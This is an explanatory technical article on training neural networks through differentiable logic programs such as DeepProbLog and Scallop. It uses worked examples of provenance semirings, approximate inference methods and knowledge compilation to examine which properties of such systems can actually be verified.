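# Training neural networks through differentiable logic programs: what it makes checkable

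## Logic programs as part of a trained network, and what could be checked

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from data, with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit rules. One design places a logic program after a neural network, called the perception network. The perception network takes raw input, such as an image, a sound or a sentence, and outputs probabilities for symbols. A symbol is a discrete fact, such as "this digit is 4". The logic program then computes the answer from the symbols, using rules that a person wrote. Training propagates the error in the answer back through the rules to adjust the network. A logic program in a form that allows this is called a symbolic layer.

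Supporters hold that such a system is easier to specify and verify than one large network that maps raw input straight to an answer. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), a statement of design principles by seventeen researchers, states that sound symbolic reasoning inside learned components enables "verifiable constraints on model outputs". How much can be verified this way depends on which parts of the system the rules apply to.

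### Facts, rules and queries

Datalog is a language of if-then rules over tables of facts. It dates from 1977 and began as a query language for databases. Its present uses include program analysis, reverse engineering and machine learning, according to *Distributed Datalog at Scale with Worst-Case Optimal Joins* (2026). The user supplies base facts, and the rules derive further facts from them. Take three one-way roads between four towns, and two rules for when one town is reachable from another:

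```
edge(1,2).  edge(2,3).  edge(3,4).
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).
path(X,Y) :- path(X,Z), edge(Z,Y).
```

":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and capital letters stand for variables. So there is a path from X to Y if a road joins them, or if there is a path from X to some town Z and a road from Z to Y. The last rule is recursive because "path" appears on both sides.

In each round, a Datalog engine applies the rules to everything derived so far. The first round yields path(1,2), path(2,3) and path(3,4). The second adds path(1,3) and path(2,4), the third adds path(1,4), and the fourth adds nothing, so the engine stops. The program's meaning is this complete set of derivable facts, which doesn't depend on the order of the rules. A query finds the facts that match a pattern. For example, path(1,X) returns towns 2, 3 and 4.

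Plain Datalog always halts. Frisk, Im and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Convergence of Iterative Methods for Datalogo* that each round derives at least one new fact, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of facts in the output, and evaluation takes polynomial time. They study a generalization in which facts carry values from an algebra called a semiring instead of true or false.

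### Facts with probabilities

A perception network is rarely certain, so the program that uses its output has to work with uncertain facts. *ProbLog* (De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen, 2007) provides a tool for this. It extends Prolog, a more general logic language whose syntax contains Datalog's, by attaching a probability to each clause of a program. These probabilities define a random program that includes each clause independently with its stated probability. The success probability of a query is the chance that the query succeeds in this random program.

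A standard example has three uncertain facts. There is a burglary with probability 0.1, there is an earthquake with probability 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm, if it rings, with probability 0.5. Two rules make the alarm ring if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and a further rule makes Mary call if the alarm rings and she hears it. Each way of setting the three facts to true or false is a possible world, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its settings. Mary calls in three of the eight worlds:

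- burglary only, and she hears: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04
- earthquake only, and she hears: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09
- both, and she hears: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

The success probability of "Mary calls" is their sum, 0.14.

In ProbLog, a person writes down the 0.1 or a learning procedure fits it as a fixed number. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) let a neural network compute it for each input. They call a relation whose probabilities come from a network a neural predicate. The network's outputs only have to be valid as probabilities, so for a choice among several classes they must add up to one. Everything after the neural predicate is ordinary ProbLog.

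### Adding two handwritten digits

The usual demonstration, and by now a standard benchmark, is to add two handwritten digits from MNIST, a well-known collection of digit images. The input is a pair of images and the label is their sum. The program has two lines:

```
nn(reader, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: shows(Image,D).
total(A,B,S) :- shows(A,M), shows(B,N), S is M+N.
```

The first line declares the neural predicate: run the network named "reader" on an image and treat its ten outputs as the probabilities that the image shows a 0, a 1 and so on up to 9. The second line is the rule for addition: if image A shows M and image B shows N, their total S is M+N. Write p_i for the probability that the first image shows digit i, and q_j for the probability that the second shows j. The program then gives each of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, the probability

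P(sum = z) = Σ p_i · q_j, over all pairs with i + j = z.

Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, so the label is 1. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) work through this case in the longer version of the DeepProbLog work. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". Only the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to 1, so the probability of the correct sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

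The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 0.69 here. It would be zero if the program gave the correct sum a probability of one. Reducing it requires calculating how the 0.50 depends on each network output. Raising p_0 by a small amount raises the result 0.6 times as much, because the formula multiplies p_0 by q_1. Raising p_1 raises the result only 0.2 times as much. Since the ten outputs for an image must add up to one, the resulting step raises the first image's output for "0" and lowers its outputs for the other nine digits. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, then carries the correction into the network's internal parameters.

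The network receives pairs of images and their sums, but no labels for the individual digits. Anything it learns about single digits comes from the rule, which makes digits useful for getting sums right. This is called label supervision, which means training on inputs and final answers without labels for the symbols in between. A single example may not determine the digits. If the sum is 1, for instance, either image could be the 0.

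As a baseline, Manhaeve and colleagues used the same data to train a network that takes both images and picks one of the 19 sums directly. With 30,000 training pairs, the baseline reached 93.5% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 97.2% for the network with the program. With 3,000 pairs, the baseline reached 78.3% and the program-based system 92.2%. With 300 pairs, they reached 23.6% and 67.2%, though the program-based system's results varied widely from run to run at that size. They attribute the difference to the baseline having to learn roughly 100 combinations of digits, while the network behind the neural predicate has to tell apart only ten digits.

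They also moved the digit network, without further training, into a program for adding two-digit numbers. It got 93.4% of the sums right. A plain network trained on 15,000 examples of the new task got 60.9% right.

Apart from accuracy, the two designs differ in what a person can inspect when a sum is wrong: the system with the logic program has a written rule and a pair of digits, while the plain network has neither.

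Digit addition needs no recursion, so it is a modest test of a logic language. Li, Huang and Naik (2023) give a richer example in which they use *Scallop*, a language based on Datalog, for a simplified Pac-Man game on a five-by-five grid. The perception network takes the image of each cell and outputs the probabilities that it holds the player, the goal or an enemy. The rules define a cell as safe if it holds no enemy, define a path recursively as a chain of safe cells, and select a move if a path leads from the next cell to the goal. The only training signal is a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Because the path rule is recursive, the same few lines also work for larger grids.

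In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that use rules only to shape the training loss from methods that keep the rules in the model when it makes predictions. They note that the first kind doesn't guarantee that later predictions will be consistent with the rules. They count DeepProbLog as the second kind.

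### Four meanings of "checkable"

Claims that these systems are verifiable or interpretable conflate at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The simplest check is for a person to read the rules. Anyone who knows the notation can confirm that the addition rule describes addition. Li and colleagues make this point when they write that Datalog's rule-based form "makes programs easier to write, debug, and verify". Readability is a property of the program text, so the rules can be checked this way before there is a network.

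An output is valid if it is consistent with the rules, given the predicted symbols. If a system that adds digits reads a 3 as a 5, reads a 4 correctly, and answers 9, the answer is valid but wrong. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty during training encourages a network to follow a rule but lets it trade the rule off against other goals, whereas an explicit layer at run time can check an output and reject it if it breaks the rule. The researchers add that enforcement guarantees only that outputs meet a formal specification, which may not capture what the user wanted.

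Certified robustness is a proof that no change to the input within a stated size alters the output. For classifiers, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) defines a system f as robust at a correctly classified input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many such x′. However, a certificate covers only the inputs near x, and a different photograph of the same scene may lie far outside that range.

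Grounding is the match between a learned symbol and what it names in the world. The symbol "this digit is 4" is well grounded if the network gives it a high probability for images of fours and a low one for everything else. Label supervision checks grounding only indirectly, through the final answers. In another experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues, two networks each look at one of two coins, and the label records only whether the coins show the same side. If both networks call heads "tails" and tails "heads", every answer is still right even though the symbols are swapped, which the literature calls a reasoning shortcut. Reading the rules would not reveal the swap. Marra and colleagues observe that an explanation drawn from the rules is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

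### The case for checkability in seven claims

Supporters seldom set out their case as a list. Taken apart, it consists of seven claims, which call for different kinds of evidence.

1. Training follows the meaning of the written program. Manhaeve and colleagues extended ProbLog so as to keep "the semantics, the inference mechanism, as well as the implementation". The probability that enters the loss is then the one that the program defines, and a person who reads the program knows what the network is learning to satisfy.

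2. Computers can do this at useful sizes. Li and colleagues present Scallop as a more scalable successor to DeepProbLog, which replaces Prolog with Datalog and relaxes the exact treatment of probability. Marra and colleagues list the belief that neurosymbolic systems cannot scale among the field's misconceptions.

3. The outputs obey the rules. The symbolic layer stays in place after training, so it computes every answer that the system gives, including answers to inputs unlike any in the training data. Once the symbols are fixed, this claim follows from the design and needs no experiment. It makes an answer valid but not necessarily correct, because the program also applies the rules to misread digits.

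4. Existing tools can verify the whole system, network and program together. Manginas and colleagues turn the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications and attach it to the network's outputs. The result is a single computational graph, in a format that verifiers for ordinary neural networks already accept.

5. The symbols are correctly grounded. Manhaeve and colleagues write that the digit network, trained on sums alone, can serve in arbitrary tasks involving digits, which requires that its "4" really means four. The hope that users can trace a prediction back to its symbols, and correct the wrong ones, rests on the same assumption.

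6. Measured behavior is better. On eight applications Li and colleagues report accuracy equal or superior to that of leading models, along with gains in data efficiency and generalization. In the Pac-Man game their system won 99.4% of test games after 50 training games, while a purely neural one won 84.9% after 50,000.

7. These gains come from training through the program. One could also train a digit recognizer separately, on labeled digits, and put an ordinary addition program behind it. That system would have the same readable rule and the same valid outputs. The claim is that sending the error back through the rules contributes something that this simpler arrangement lacks.

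## How a Datalog program carries probabilities and gradients

The first of the seven claims, that training follows the meaning of the written program, holds for DeepProbLog by construction. Systems built on Datalog often train on a number other than the program's exact probability, and a setting outside the rules determines which number. Judging the claim for these systems requires understanding how numbers pass through if-then rules.

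### Tags on facts

The method comes from database research. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) looked at four kinds of table, with rows annotated by true-or-false conditions, probabilistic events, lists of the source rows behind them, or numbers of copies. Answering a query took almost the same calculation in all four cases. When a query joins two rows, it combines their annotations, or tags, with an operation that acts as an "and", which later work writes as ⊗. When a query produces the same row in two ways, it merges the tags with an operation that acts as an "or", which later work writes as ⊕.

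A set of tags with these two operations is a commutative semiring if it has two special elements, 0 and 1, and obeys these laws for all tags x, y and z:

- Order and grouping make no difference to ⊕, nor to ⊗.
- 0 ⊕ x = x, and 1 ⊗ x = x.
- 0 ⊗ x = 0.
- x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z).

A provenance semiring is a commutative semiring whose elements serve as tags on facts. The tag 0 marks a fact as absent and 1 marks it as present. Green and colleagues proved that the usual identities of database queries, such as a join distributing over a union, hold for tagged tables if and only if the tags form a commutative semiring. Query engines rely on those identities when they rearrange a query to run it faster, so without the semiring laws a fact's tag could depend on the engine's plan.

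A small program will serve as the example from here on. Suppose a network looks at an aerial photograph and estimates whether four stretches of road, a, b, c and d, are open. Two routes lead to the destination, and both begin with a:

```
reach :- a, b.
reach :- a, c, d.
```

Leaving the inputs as symbols gives "reach" the tag ab + acd, which Green and colleagues call a provenance polynomial. It records every way of deriving the fact. They proved that one can compute the polynomial once, then substitute values from any commutative semiring and get the same result as calculating with those values directly. In one of their examples, an output row has the polynomial 2r² + rs. If the table holds five copies of row r and one of row s, the output contains 2 × 25 + 5 = 55 copies of that row. For "reach", substituting true and false gives the ordinary Datalog answer, and substituting 1 for each road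 gives 2, the number of derivations. In a recursive program, a fact's tag is the ⊕ of the contributions from all its derivation trees, and each tree contributes the ⊗ of the tags of the input facts at its leaves.

Probabilities don't fit this scheme directly. Suppose the four roads are open independently with probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the first route is open with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. Both routes use road a, so the probability that at least one is open is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.44) = 0.412. If they shared no road, it would be 1 − 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.496. An operation that takes only 0.30 and 0.28 as inputs can't give the right answer in both cases.

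One solution is to use logical formulas as tags and turn them into probabilities only at the end. Li's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop*, sets up exact inference this way. Each uncertain input fact gets its own true-or-false variable, the rules build a formula for each derived fact, and weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of all truth assignments that satisfy the formula. This last step can take exponential time. The alternative is to use simpler tags and accept an approximate probability. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, show that many, if not most, extensions of probabilistic logic programming fit one algebraic framework, so the two options differ mainly in their tags and the operations on them.

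### Scallop's language and its seven-part interface

Scallop, the language behind the Pac-Man example, extends Datalog with negation, with aggregation such as counting, and with arithmetic and calls to outside functions. A programmer can attach probabilities to facts and to rules, and can declare that certain facts exclude each other:

```
rel safe(x, y) = cell(x, y) and not enemy(x, y)
rel 0.9::slippery(r) = icy(r)
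```

The second rule holds with 90% confidence. Scallop implements it by adding a hidden fact with probability 0.9 to the rule's conditions.

Two features matter to anyone who checks such a program by reading it. If an outside function fails, for example on a division by zero, Scallop by default drops that derivation without warning, though Li mentions options for reporting such errors. Scallop programs also aren't guaranteed to halt, as plain Datalog programs are, because arithmetic can create values that were not in the input.

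The compiler translates a program into operations on tables. Every operation also handles tags, and how it does so can be chosen. Li and colleagues define a provenance as a tuple of seven parts: the set of tags, 0, 1, ⊕, ⊗, a negation ⊖, and a test for whether a tag has stopped changing. The first five parts should form a commutative semiring. Negation must turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

When a rule negates the enemy table, plain Datalog removes a cell from the list of safe cells if that table contains it. Scallop keeps the cell and gives it the tag t₁ ⊗ (⊖ t₂), where t₁ is the cell's tag and t₂ is the enemy's. With exact probabilities, t₁ = 0.9 and t₂ = 0.1 give 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The compiler rejects programs in which a fact depends on its own negation. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) describes the interaction between full negation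 and recursion as "notoriously difficult", which explains why such a restriction is attractive.

### Why recursion needs absorption

Recursion also restricts how tags can be combined. For example, we can apply the path rules from the previous section to a road from town 1 to town 2 that is open with probability 0.4 and a ring road from town 2 back to itself that is open with probability 0.5. A traveler can go directly from town 1 to town 2, or continue round the ring any number of times. With ordinary addition and multiplication, the tag of path(1,2) grows from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7 and approaches 0.8. The correct probability is 0.4, because the ring road doesn't help anyone reach town 2.

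The law that prevents this is absorption:

t₁ ⊕ (t₁ ⊗ t₂) = t₁

A derivation adds nothing if it needs everything that another derivation needs and something more. Using max for ⊕ and min for ⊗ satisfies this law, and the ring road then gives max(0.4, min(0.4, 0.5)) = 0.4.

Frisk and colleagues state the general condition. A semiring is p-stable if, for every element u, the sum 1 ⊕ u ⊕ u² ⊕ … no longer changes after the term u^p. With ordinary addition and u = 0.5, the sums run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and never stop changing. For p = 0 the condition reduces to 1 ⊕ u = 1, and *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) notes that the absorptive semirings are exactly the 0-stable ones. *Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* (2021) proves that every program converges if and only if the semiring is stable, and that a program over a 0-stable semiring converges in at most N rounds, where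 N is the number of facts the program could possibly derive. *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (2021) gives the intuition for absorptive semirings. Derivation trees above a certain size contribute nothing to the result, so the engine can ignore the infinitely many larger trees.

Even with absorption, the engine may have to run longer than plain Datalog, because the tag of a known fact can still improve. Li and colleagues trace this in a maze of three by three cells. The player stands in one corner and the flag is in another corner on the same side. The cell between them contains an enemy with probability 0.9, and the center contains one with probability 0.8. With max and min as the operations, the engine finds the direct route in the second round and tags the fact that the player can reach the flag with 0.1. In the fourth round it finds a route through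 the center, which raises the tag to 0.2. In the sixth it finds the longer route around the edge, which raises the tag to 0.9. The seventh round changes nothing, so the engine stops. Plain Datalog would have stopped after four rounds, because by then it has derived every path fact.

### Values that carry their gradients

Training needs more than a value for "reach". It also needs the gradient, which states how much the value would change for a small change in each input. Scallop obtains both in one pass by using dual numbers as tags. A dual number is a pair (v, g) of a value v and a list g with one derivative per input. The input for road a starts as (0.5, [1, 0, 0, 0]), because changing a changes a itself one for one and leaves the other inputs alone. The operations follow the rules of school calculus:

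- (v₁, g₁) + (v₂, g₂) = (v₁ + v₂, g₁ + g₂)
- (v₁, g₁) × (v₂, g₂) = (v₁v₂, v₂g₁ + v₁g₂)
- 1 − (v, g) = (1 − v, −g)

Max and min return whichever of the two pairs has the larger or smaller value, gradient included.

Multiplying the tags for a and b gives (0.30, [0.6, 0.5, 0, 0]), and multiplying those for a, c and d gives (0.28, [0.56, 0, 0.4, 0.35]). From here on, the result depends on the provenance. Scallop has eight differentiable provenances, and Li and colleagues describe three in detail.

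**Max-min** uses max for "or" and min for "and". A route gets the lowest score among its roads, and the destination gets the highest score among its routes. Both routes score 0.5 because of road a, so "reach" gets 0.5. The gradient is 1 for a and zero for the other roads. At most one input receives a gradient, so the method is very fast but provides very little learning signal.

**Add-multiply** uses multiplication for "and" and addition, capped at 1, for "or". It gives 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which both routes are open. All four roads receive gradients that are too large. When the cap takes effect, Scallop limits the value but leaves the gradient unchanged. Addition is not absorptive, so the tags in a recursive program could keep growing forever. To avoid this, Scallop uses a stopping test that always succeeds, which ends the iteration once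 no new facts appear, even if the tags are still changing. In the maze above, that would be before the engine has found the safe route. Li and colleagues therefore call this provenance less suitable for complex recursive programs.

**Top-k proofs** carries formulas but limits how many proofs they contain. A proof is a set of input facts that suffices to derive an answer, here {a, b} or {a, c, d}. After every "and" and every "or", the engine ranks the proofs by probability and keeps the best k. At the end, it computes a probability from the remaining proofs by weighted model counting with dual numbers, which correctly handles overlaps among those proofs. With k = 1, the engine keeps only {a, b} and gives "reach" a probability of 0.30, while with k = 2 it keeps both proofs and the answer is exact.

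| Version | Value of "reach" | Gradient for a | for b | for c | for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.412 | 0.824 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Max-min | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-multiply | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Top-1 proof | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The exact gradient for c is a × d × (1 − b) = 0.16, because road c only matters when a and d are open and b is closed. Under top-1, the gradient for c is zero, so the network learns nothing about c from this photograph.

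If the label is "reachable", each training step raises a and b, which widens the first route's lead over the second. If b is in fact closed and the second route is open, this teaches the network a mistake about b that only other photographs can correct. Exact inference would also raise b, but it would raise c and d too. If the label is "not reachable", each step lowers a and b. Once b falls below 0.56, the second route becomes more probable, and the gradient moves from b to c and d.

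Larger values of k reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. In an illustration from Li, a program looks for an animal in a certain position. It has three proofs that an object is an animal, because the object might be a giraffe (0.83), a tiger (0.08) or a wolf (0.02), and three proofs that the position is right (0.77, 0.71 and 0.69). These combine into nine proofs, and the best three (0.64, 0.59 and 0.57) all use the giraffe, so the tiger and wolf probabilities receive no gradient.

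For this reason Li also offers an "optimal-k" method, which selects the k proofs that together cover the most probability. Take three proofs {a, b}, {a, c} and {d}, now with probabilities 0.5 for a, 0.9 for b and c, and 0.4 for d. The two most probable proofs are the first two, at 0.45 each, but both depend on a, so together they cover only 0.495. Pairing {a, b} with {d} covers 0.67 and gives d a gradient. Finding the best selection requires trying every subset, so Scallop can also choose proofs greedily, though this sometimes misses the best selection.

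In practice k is often 1, the value Li and colleagues used for the Pac-Man game. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs Scallop's reasoning on graphics processors and supports only the top-1 version of the method, with a fixed proof size limit of 300. Biberstein and colleagues found this version "sufficient for most practical applications" and used it for all four of their training tasks.

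### Facts that exclude each other

The inputs in the example so far are independent, but a digit classifier's outputs are not, because an image can show a 0 or a 1 but not both. In the digit-addition example from the previous section, the two ways of getting the sum 1 had probabilities 0.48 and 0.02. They can't both occur, so adding them is correct, and add-multiply, which was the furthest off of the three methods for "reach", returns the exact 0.50. Max-min returns 0.6, and top-1 returns 0.48.

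The computed probability can also be too high. Li gives the example of an object that is red with probability 0.9 or green with probability 0.1, and a rule that checks whether it is both, which should have probability zero. A provenance that keeps proofs can enforce this by discarding any proof that contains two mutually exclusive facts. The simpler tags don't record where a number came from, so min gives 0.1 and multiplication gives 0.09. Declaring facts mutually exclusive in the program therefore affects the result only under some provenances.

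### Lower bounds, and what negation does to them

Unlike the other two approximations, top-k proofs never returns a number above the true probability if the program has no negation. A derived fact holds if at least one of its proofs holds, so dropping proofs can lower its probability but not raise it. The same is true of dropping proofs partway through a derivation, because lowering the probability of an input to "and" or "or" never raises the probability of the result. Li also gives an upper limit on the error, the sum of the probabilities of the dropped proofs. For "reach", the error is 0.412 − 0.30 = 0.112, which is below the dropped route's probability of 0.28.

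A lower bound is enough to check that a probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose a rule permits an action only when a path is open with probability above 0.9. If a negation-free program reports 0.93 after dropping proofs, the exact probability is also above 0.9, given the network's inputs. Max-min doesn't provide a lower bound because its result can be too high or too low. It overestimates "reach", but gives 0.5 for a fact with two independent proofs of probability 0.5 each, when the exact value is 0.75.

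Negation breaks the guarantee. Suppose a cell is dangerous if it holds an enemy (0.7) or a trap (0.6), and safe if it is not dangerous:

```
rel dangerous(x) = enemy(x) or trap(x)
rel safe(x) = cell(x) and not dangerous(x)
```

The cell is safe with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Under top-1, the engine keeps the enemy as the only proof of danger and drops the trap, which underestimates the danger. Negating the remaining proof gives "no enemy", so the engine overestimates the probability of safety as 0.30, two and a half times the true value. Setting k = 2 fixes this example, but k = 3 produces the same error when there are four separate hazards.

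Scallop trims again after negating, so negation doesn't always turn the lower bound into an upper bound. The negation of the single kept proof for "reach" is "a is closed or b is closed", with probability 0.70. Top-1 then keeps only the likelier half, "a is closed", which gives 0.50. This is too low, because the exact probability that the destination is unreachable is 0.588. Li states the error limit without excluding negation, but the error for the dangerous cell exceeds it. The exact formula for "safe" has one proof, with probability 0.12, and the error is 0.18.

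Negating a set of proofs is part of the difficulty because it can take an exponential number of steps. Li describes a variant that leaves the negated formula as a list of conditions that must all hold, and keeps only the k conditions least likely to be met when the list gets too long. Discarding a condition makes the formula easier to satisfy, so this trimming raises the probability.

### What a reader of the rules can rely on

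When every input is 0 or 1, all these versions give the plain Datalog answer. On those two values, min and multiplication both behave as "and", max and capped addition both behave as "or", and 1 − x behaves as "not". A proof of true facts has probability 1, so top-k never drops it in favor of a false one. For recursive programs under add-multiply, the engine has to delete facts with the tag 0 as they arise, which Scallop supports. Otherwise the early stop can cut off a true derivation. So a person who reads the two rules for "reach" knows what the system will answer when the network gives every symbol a probability of 0 or 1.

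When the network is uncertain, the answer depends on how the program combines probabilities as well as on the rules. Suppose the surrounding software treats the destination as reachable when the value is at least 0.5. With the same rules and network outputs, the answer is then yes under max-min and add-multiply, but no under top-1 and the exact probability.

Logically equivalent programs can also produce different probabilities. If the rule for safe cells is instead written as "no enemy and no trap", top-1 returns the correct 0.12 rather than 0.30. Add-multiply has a similar weakness, because capping the sum at 1 breaks the distributive law. Suppose x and y each have probability 0.9 and z has probability 0.5. A program that first derives "x or y" and then combines it with z gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A program with one rule for "x and z" and another for "y and z" gets 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The exact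 value is 0.495. Li and colleagues allow provenances that violate some of the laws, on the grounds that they can still be useful. But a reviewer who tidies up the rules may unintentionally change both the outputs and what the network learns.

Li and colleagues recommend starting with top-k proofs and k = 3, and compare choosing a provenance to hyperparameter tuning, the search for training settings that work well. Their experiments support this, with top-k proofs doing best on six tasks, add-multiply on two and max-min on one. This is sensible engineering advice, but for someone who wants to verify the system, it means that the program's interpretation of uncertainty was chosen for its accuracy on test data. A specification of such a system would have to include the provenance and the value of k along with the rules.

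How much this matters in training is harder to say. Marra and colleagues note that approximate inference changes the learning signal and potentially its guarantees. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) contrasts existing approximations, including Scallop's, with a new estimator whose gradients are correct on average. It also proves that approximating the gradient becomes tractable as the network's outputs approach 0 or 1. This helps more late in training than at the start, when the outputs are far from 0 and 1 and the gradients determine which symbols the network learns to tell apart. Methods can also agree on values but differ on gradients. With all four roads at exactly 1, every version gives "reach" the value 1, but the gradient for c is 0 under exact inference and 1 under add-multiply.

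The first claim therefore holds for exact inference, but for Scallop's approximations it holds only when the symbols are certain. With exact inference, software can also check part of the claim. *XLOG* (2026), an engine that runs logic programs on graphics processors, compiles a formula into a circuit for computing probabilities, then produces a machine-checked proof that the circuit and formula are logically equivalent. Max-min and add-multiply tags are numbers that don't include a formula, so this check isn't possible for them.

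## Exact probabilities and the cost of compiling a program

Exact inference keeps training faithful to the written program, but it can require a great deal of computation. The second claim, that computers can do exact inference at useful sizes, depends on how quickly the amount of computation grows.

Manginas and colleagues use a self-driving car as their running example. One network looks at a dashcam image and estimates whether there is a red light (0.6) and whether there is a car in front (0.8). A second network looks at the same image and selects an action, with 0.3 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking. The program has two rules:

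- If there is a red light or a car in front, brake.
- Accelerate if and only if not braking.

The task is to calculate the probability that the predicted symbols satisfy both rules.

### Weighted model counting

The weighted model count (WMC) of a formula φ is

WMC(φ) = Σ Π p(v) · Π (1 − p(v))

The sum runs over the worlds that satisfy φ. For each world, the first product covers the true variables and the second covers the false ones.

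Four yes-or-no symbols give sixteen possible worlds, and five of them satisfy both rules. In four of these, the car brakes without accelerating, whatever is on the road. In the fifth, the car accelerates and the road is clear.

| Satisfying worlds | All symbols independent | Actions are one exclusive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brake, any road (four worlds) | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Accelerate, clear road (one world) | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0072 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 |
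| Total | 0.4972 | 0.724 |

The formula above treats the symbols as independent and gives 0.4972. It assigns a probability of 0.42 to worlds in which the car both brakes and accelerates or does neither, which break the second rule. If the car always does exactly one of the two, as the outputs of 0.3 and 0.7 suggest, the second rule always holds and the result is 0.724. The remaining 0.276 is the probability of accelerating towards a red light or another car.

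Manginas and colleagues define WMC for independent variables, but the polynomial they read off their circuit gives 0.724, which is the probability if "brake" and "accelerate" exclude each other. They use 0.5 as the threshold for satisfying the rules, so the same network outputs pass under that assumption but fail if the variables are independent. A specification therefore has to state which symbols are independent and which exclude each other. A programmer can get 0.724 from an ordinary counter by giving "not brake" and "not accelerate" a weight of 1 instead of 0.3 and 0.7.

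Listing the worlds works for four symbols, but each further symbol doubles their number, and 30 symbols have more than a billion. WMC is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that count solutions when a computer can check each candidate quickly. If all n variables have probability 1/2, every world has probability 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the WMC by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying worlds. A fast method for WMC would therefore be a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula, and to decide whether it has any. Even that decision is NP-complete, and no known algorithm makes it in polynomial time. Plain Datalog takes polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the probabilities.

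### Circuits that make counting easy

Knowledge compilation does the hard part of computing exact probabilities once, before training. It rewrites the program's formula so that multiplying for "and" and adding for "or" gives the exact result. In the "reach" program from the previous section, the destination is reachable if roads a and b are open, or if a, c and d are. Applied to that formula, the two operations gave 0.58 instead of the exact 0.412. After rewriting, the condition becomes that a is open, and either b is open, or b is closed and both c and d are open. The same operations then give 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.412.

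The second version works because its "or" is deterministic, meaning its branches can never be true together. Their probabilities therefore add. Each "and" must also be decomposable, meaning its branches share no variables, so that their probabilities multiply. The formula for both routes being open, "(a and b) and (a and c and d)", isn't decomposable. Multiplying the probabilities of its two branches gives 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084, half the true probability of 0.168, because the product includes road a's probability twice.

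A circuit with both properties, in which "not" applies only to single variables, is in deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. Compilers such as D4 produce one by splitting into cases. D4 picks a variable and compiles the formula once with it true and once with it false, which creates a deterministic "or". When the remaining formula breaks into parts that share no variables, D4 compiles each part and joins them with a decomposable "and".

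For the driving rules, the compiler could start with "brake". If the car brakes, the first rule holds whatever is on the road, and the second forbids accelerating. If it doesn't brake, the second rule requires it to accelerate and the first requires a clear road. The result is a d-DNNF:

```
(brake and not accelerate)
or (not brake and accelerate and not red_light and not car_in_front)
```

Replacing the logical operations in the compiled program with arithmetic turns it into an arithmetic circuit. A forward pass through the circuit computes the weighted model count (WMC), and a backward pass computes its exact gradients with respect to all inputs. Each pass takes time linear in the circuit's size.

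Sentential decision diagrams, or SDDs, are d-DNNF circuits in which a fixed tree determines how each "and" divides up the variables. SDDs are canonical for a given tree, so logically equivalent formulas compile to the same circuit (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024, *KLay*). A reviewer who has tidied up a rule can therefore check that its meaning hasn't changed by comparing the two circuits. Two SDDs that share a tree are also easy to combine, so a compiler can build a large SDD from smaller ones. However, current compilers can't construct an SDD for some formulas that have a manageable d-DNNF.

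### When one compilation is enough

The compiled circuit has placeholders for the probabilities, which are filled in for each input. The driving rules are the same for every dashcam image, so one circuit works for the whole training run and all later use. Adding two handwritten digits requires a single circuit with 19 outputs, one for each possible sum. But if each input has its own facts, such as a different family tree in each text, the formula changes and the compiler may have to start again.

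Compilation is also worthwhile only if there are enough queries, or large enough ones. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) compares compiled circuits with conventional search-based reasoners on formal descriptions of categories and their members. With fewer than 10,000 members, both approaches took less than a second.

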